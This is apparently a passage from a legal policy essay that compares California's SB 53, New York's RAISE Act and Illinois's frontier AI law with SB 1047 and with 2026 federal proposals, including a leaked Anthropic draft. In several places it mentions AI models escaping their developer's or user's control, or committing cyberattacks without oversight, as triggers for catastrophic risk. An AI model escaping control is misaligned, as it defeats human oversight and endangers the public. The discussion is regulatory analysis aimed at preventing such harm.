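The earlier version of the bill that the Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Critics objected that the second criterion would cover more and more models as methods improved, and Wiener removed it in June. It would have partly met Newsom's concern, though it might still have missed a specialized model that was dangerous in biology and poor at everything else.

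Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. Rules based on how people use a model make sense for hospitals and employers, which a regulator can identify and inspect, but they do much less about a terrorist who downloads a model and uses it in secret. TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected that such rules would let companies develop dangerous systems and then restrict uses that nobody could control. This criticism is especially strong for models with open weights.

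Lawmakers would need a broader law, or one that measures danger directly, to address Newsom's objection about small models. They would also have to exempt much of what large models do to address his objection about basic uses. Newsom did not explain how to combine these changes. Most opponents had asked for neither, and instead wanted higher thresholds, fewer duties or no state law at all. A capability test that covered small models would have alarmed Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla more than the bill he vetoed.

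Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that Congress should handle the issue (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Wiener responded that companies building a powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, Legal Dive reported. Newsom had also faulted the bill for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. That September he convened a group of experts, co-led by Fei-Fei Li, to advise the state on frontier models.

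## What later laws and federal bills kept

The experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote his next bill, SB 53, to put it into practice. In a July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill narrower than SB 1047 and its approach "light-touch". The bill required developers to explain how they managed catastrophic risks but did not prescribe a standard for managing them. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York and Illinois then adopted laws that follow it closely.

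All three states kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases, its duty to take reasonable care and the Attorney General's power to sue for damages.

### Three laws from one template

New York started with a bill much closer to SB 1047. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original provisions with a close copy of California's law. A 2025 version from the New York State Senate had forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical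 harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
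| Large frontier developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Private right to sue over violations | Only for whistleblowers; no express bar on others | Expressly none | Expressly none |

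Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the successor to SB 1047's safety protocol. The framework describes, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, how the results affect its decision to release a model, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. When the company releases a new model, it must summarize its risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders took part in them. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any risks it has found in its internal use of its models.

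Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Under all three laws, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also covered models that "assist in" a cyberattack, but the enacted text does not. A model that gives a human hacker instructions for disabling a power grid therefore presents a catastrophic risk only if it meets one of the other conditions. The three laws use these definitions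 to determine which dangers a framework must address. SB 1047 used its definition of critical harm partly to determine when a developer had to pay.

Changing the thresholds will be harder than it would have been under SB 1047, which let a state agency update the compute figure. Under *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), the Department of Technology only sends the Legislature recommendations each year, starting by January 1, 2027. New York lets an office in its Department of Financial Services write rules, including new reporting requirements.

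Illinois added an audit requirement. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and bars it from making payment depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. Because the audit tests compliance rather than model safety, a company with a weak framework can pass if it follows that framework, although the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls.

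The laws have had a small influence beyond these states. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut's SB 5 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds for its whistleblower protections.

### From training cost to revenue

SB 1047 spared smaller companies by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 had no dollar threshold at first. In July 2025, the Assembly committee proposed an annual revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, and the enacted law raised it to $500 million. New York's bill originally had a training-cost threshold much like SB 1047's, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopted SB 53's coverage.

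Revenue has practical advantages over training cost. A company already calculates its revenue for its accounts and taxes, while the cost of a training run depends on which rental price the company uses and how efficiently it runs its chips. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company knows in January whether it counts as large. The law also includes the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), so a large corporation cannot avoid the threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

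The revenue threshold protects small firms but gives less protection to universities, because a major research university can take in billions of dollars a year. Universities avoid coverage mainly because they rarely have the computing power to reach 10^26 operations. New York also exempts accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium.

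Revenue is a worse measure of danger than training cost. Training cost was a crude measure, but it was specific to the model and usually rose with compute, whereas revenue includes everything the company sells. A carmaker with billions in sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained one model just above the compute threshold, while an AI laboratory with a far more capable model and few customers would not. If the laboratory's sales later passed $500 million, its legal duties would grow even though the model had not changed.

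The threshold makes more sense as a measure of which companies can afford to comply. A company with $500 million in revenue can pay for a safety team and a compliance department, but a company with less revenue can also pay for them with investors' money.

### A start-up with money but little revenue

Suppose a start-up that has raised $2 billion and earns $30 million a year trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. At $2 an hour for the example chip used earlier, the compute costs about $208 million.

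SB 1047 would have covered this model, so the start-up would have been subject to all of the bill's duties and could have owed damages if it breached them and a catastrophe followed.

Under the three enacted laws, the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. It does not need a safety framework. None of the laws requires it to test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, or to publish the results of any such test. In Illinois, it does not need an audit either.

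Even if the start-up ignored its duties and published nothing, it would not risk the main civil penalties, because all three laws apply them only to large frontier developers. California officials might still try to use the state's general law against unlawful business practices, which can apply to violations of other statutes. An employee whom the company punished for reporting a serious danger could also sue under SB 53.

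The result changes if a bigger company controls the start-up, because the bigger company's revenue then counts too. An ordinary minority investment, however large, would probably not amount to control.

California's legislators knew about this gap. SB 53's findings state that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. The Department of Technology must also recommend changes to make the definition of a large frontier developer fit "well-resourced" companies. A start-up with $2 billion is well resourced in any ordinary sense, so the department could recommend covering companies that exceed either the revenue threshold or a threshold for spending on compute. New York's earlier text covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models.

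This gap is especially serious for open weights. A start-up with a closed model usually needs paying customers to cover the cost of running it at scale, so widespread use tends to bring revenue. Anyone can run published weights without paying the developer, so millions of people could use the start-up's model while its revenue stayed at $30 million.

### Open weights and modified copies

None of the three laws exempts open-weight models or puts special duties on them. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that publishes weights must issue the same transparency report as one that opens an API. The cybersecurity provisions cover only unreleased weights. The laws also impose no shutdown duty, and SB 53 as enacted omits even the committee's milder proposal that developers disclose whether they could shut down models under their control.

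A large developer of an open-weight model still has to consider how others might use it. Catastrophic risk includes any foreseeable and material risk that the developer's deployment of the model would materially contribute to. If people can easily remove the model's refusals and use it to make a weapon, a framework that addresses only the unmodified model would be incomplete. But the laws do not specify any tests, whereas SB 1047 required developers to assess the risks of later modifications.

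Incident reporting rules don't fit open-weight models well. One kind of critical safety incident is an "unauthorized" modification of the weights that leads to death or injury. A developer that publishes weights normally permits people to modify them, so a fatal modification might not count as unauthorized. The developer would still have to report a catastrophe involving its model, but it is unclear whether a heavily modified copy would still count as its model.

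New York and Illinois copied SB 53's single compute threshold, which includes fine-tuning. The threshold works well when one company does all the training, but its wording can leave a gap when two companies share it. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with the same amount. The result took 1.8 × 10^26 operations in total, so it appears to be a frontier model. In California and New York, however, a frontier developer is a person who has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, and neither company has. Illinois defines the term more loosely, as a person who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the threshold, so a court there might count the first company's compute toward the second's total.

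New York also dropped an unusual provision on distillation. Its earlier text treated a model distilled from a larger frontier model as a frontier model too, even if it fell below the compute threshold. This would have closed part of the gap in SB 1047, but it would have done little about small companies, because the duties still applied only to developers that had spent heavily on compute.

### What the fines can deter

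A large frontier developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement or breaking its own framework. In Illinois, it can also be fined for failing to have an audit. A developer that has met these requirements does not owe a fine for deaths its model causes, even if thousands of people die.

The fines are probably high enough to make companies publish a framework, since writing one costs far less than the legal trouble and bad publicity of refusing. They are a much weaker incentive to keep an expensive promise. In the earlier example, a $20 million safeguard would cut the expected harm from a release by $40 million. Suppose a developer's framework promises this safeguard, but the developer skips it to beat a competitor. If each state treats this as one first violation, the fines come to at most $3 million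 once all three laws are fully in force, so a developer that considered only the fines would skip the safeguard.

SB 1047's fines would have been larger. For a first violation involving a run of 10^26 operations, the fine could have reached about $27 million at November 2026 on-demand compute prices. None of the three enacted laws creates a power to seek an injunction against a dangerous release, as SB 1047 would have, but state officials may have such powers under more general laws.

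A developer can avoid breaking its framework by weakening it. The laws require a developer to describe how it approaches each subject, but they set no minimum for what it promises. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Read literally, this deadline might let a developer lower its standards, publish a model's weights and explain the change a few weeks later. The transparency report, due at release, would give the public some warning by summarizing the developer's assessments.

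A company does not violate the rule against false statements by making an inaccurate statement in good faith if the statement was reasonable at the time. This exception protects honest scientific error, which is common in a young field, but it makes vague assurances hard to challenge.

So the main financial reason to buy the $20 million safeguard is still that victims can sue for negligence if the model causes $5 billion of harm, as they could before any of these laws. All three laws expressly preserve existing rights and remedies, unlike SB 3444, which would have removed many such claims.

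### Safety plans as evidence

Published frameworks could still affect those lawsuits. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness needs to know what the company did and what it thought it should do. Before these laws, some companies published safety policies voluntarily, in whatever detail they liked. Large frontier developers must now write such policies and, for five years, preserve the information they redact. In Illinois, a developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. That report must list any material deviations from the law's requirements, which would be very useful to a plaintiff. The laws exempt some reports from public-records requests to the government, but those exemptions would not necessarily stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copies.

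A framework will probably count as evidence of care, but it won't settle whether the company was negligent. American courts often let juries consider a company's internal safety rules, but they don't usually treat every breach as negligence. In a 2005 case about a fall at the Metropolitan Opera, New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. Otherwise companies would have a reason to adopt lower standards.

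A frontier AI framework differs from the opera house's rules because the law requires developers to follow it. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant violates a statute and causes the kind of harm that the statute was meant to prevent. A victim could argue that the presumption applies when a developer violates its framework. SB 53's findings support this argument by stating that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A developer would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law and that each company writes its own framework, so the Legislature never set a standard of care. This reply seems stronger when the developer promised something unusual in its framework and weaker when it promised a test that every competitor runs.

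New York and Illinois bar private suits over violations of their laws. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois legislators added the bar by amendment. Under either law, a victim cannot recover damages merely because a developer failed to file a document, but may still be able to use that failure as evidence in a negligence suit, since both laws preserve existing remedies. New York's law also explicitly lets a large developer blame someone else for the harm. The developer of an open-weight model could use this to blame whoever modified the model, though it probably could have done so anyway.

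Frameworks can also help defendants. A developer that promised sensible tests, ran them and acted on the results has a dated public record of its care. But victims can compare that record with other companies' frameworks, and a developer that omitted a common precaution may look careless.

### Proposals in Congress

Federal legislators spent much of 2026 deciding whether to replace these state laws. In a June draft, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced their FRONTIER Act in July, and *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate draft by Senate negotiators. It would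 put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

By December, the leading federal proposals would no longer override stronger state laws, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a remarkable political shift. The paper compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each is aimed at advanced AI models and would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

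| Proposal | Form in December 2026 | Control over releases | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Trahan | Evaluations and power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in place; the July version overrode state frontier laws |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Developers need approval before release | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies and power to block | Leaves stronger laws in place |
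| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; the company has promised changes | The government must persuade a federal court to block a model | Overrides state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The MONITOR Act relies on permission before release instead of payment for harm afterward. This suits open weights in one respect, because a regulator can refuse a release while the developer still has the only copies. But the regulator must judge in advance what a model will enable people to do, which no existing test can reliably predict.

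The SAFE AI Act would bring back some of the liability that the states left out. It would make developers liable when their models do something unintended that harms a third party. Like Rhode Island's S 358, it would probably not cover deliberate misuse.

Trahan has drafted a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a way for injured people to seek damages. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, goes further on hacking incidents, making both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for them, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions,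 lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

These liability proposals cover what AI agents do, while SB 1047 also covered what models help people do. An open-weight developer would therefore face less risk of liability if a criminal used its model for technical advice, but it could still be liable for an agent that someone built from the published weights.

None of these proposals is law. Any already introduced in Congress will lapse in January 2027, like the RISE Act, unless they pass before then.

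The Trump administration has moved toward requirements that states introduced first. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. Illinois's audit duty begins a year later. Illinois will let a developer comply with designated federal standards instead of the state's own if the federal standards require comparable risk assessments, incident reports and audits. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting.

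### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic wrote a federal bill and circulated it to legislators, and Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. Under the bill, outside evaluators would assess companies' models and practices, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

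Anthropic's draft borrows the figures that state laws use to determine which risks a company must write about, and uses them to set the minimum danger at which the government can act. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

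The risk would also have to be "foreseeable and imminent", whereas the state laws refer to a "foreseeable and material" risk. This would make it very hard to stop an open-weight release. Before release, the danger may seem remote, because someone still has to download the model, remove its safeguards and prepare an attack. By the time an attack is imminent, blocking further release would not remove the copies people already have.

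The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, where the judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports several objections from critics. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits, because they could certify themselves. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who helped promote SB 1047, points out that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law.

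Court review is useful because it makes it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic's own treatment by the executive branch explains much of the draft. Calvin's criticism of the one-sided test is weaker than it sounds, because the department would have to describe the danger to win, so the judge would hear about the harm of not acting. The combination of limits is harder to defend. The department could not set standards for evaluators or define an acceptable level of safety, and the states could not fill the gap, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress.

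Hashim says the draft improves on the July FRONTIER Act in some ways, including better provisions on company security, failures to contain a model and the risks of automated AI research. Neither Hashim nor Stanciuc reports any new right for victims to sue. Stanciuc does not include negligence law among the state laws the draft would override, so victims could presumably still seek damages. But they might lose a source of evidence if the draft overrode the state laws that require companies to publish frameworks and follow them.

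Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.
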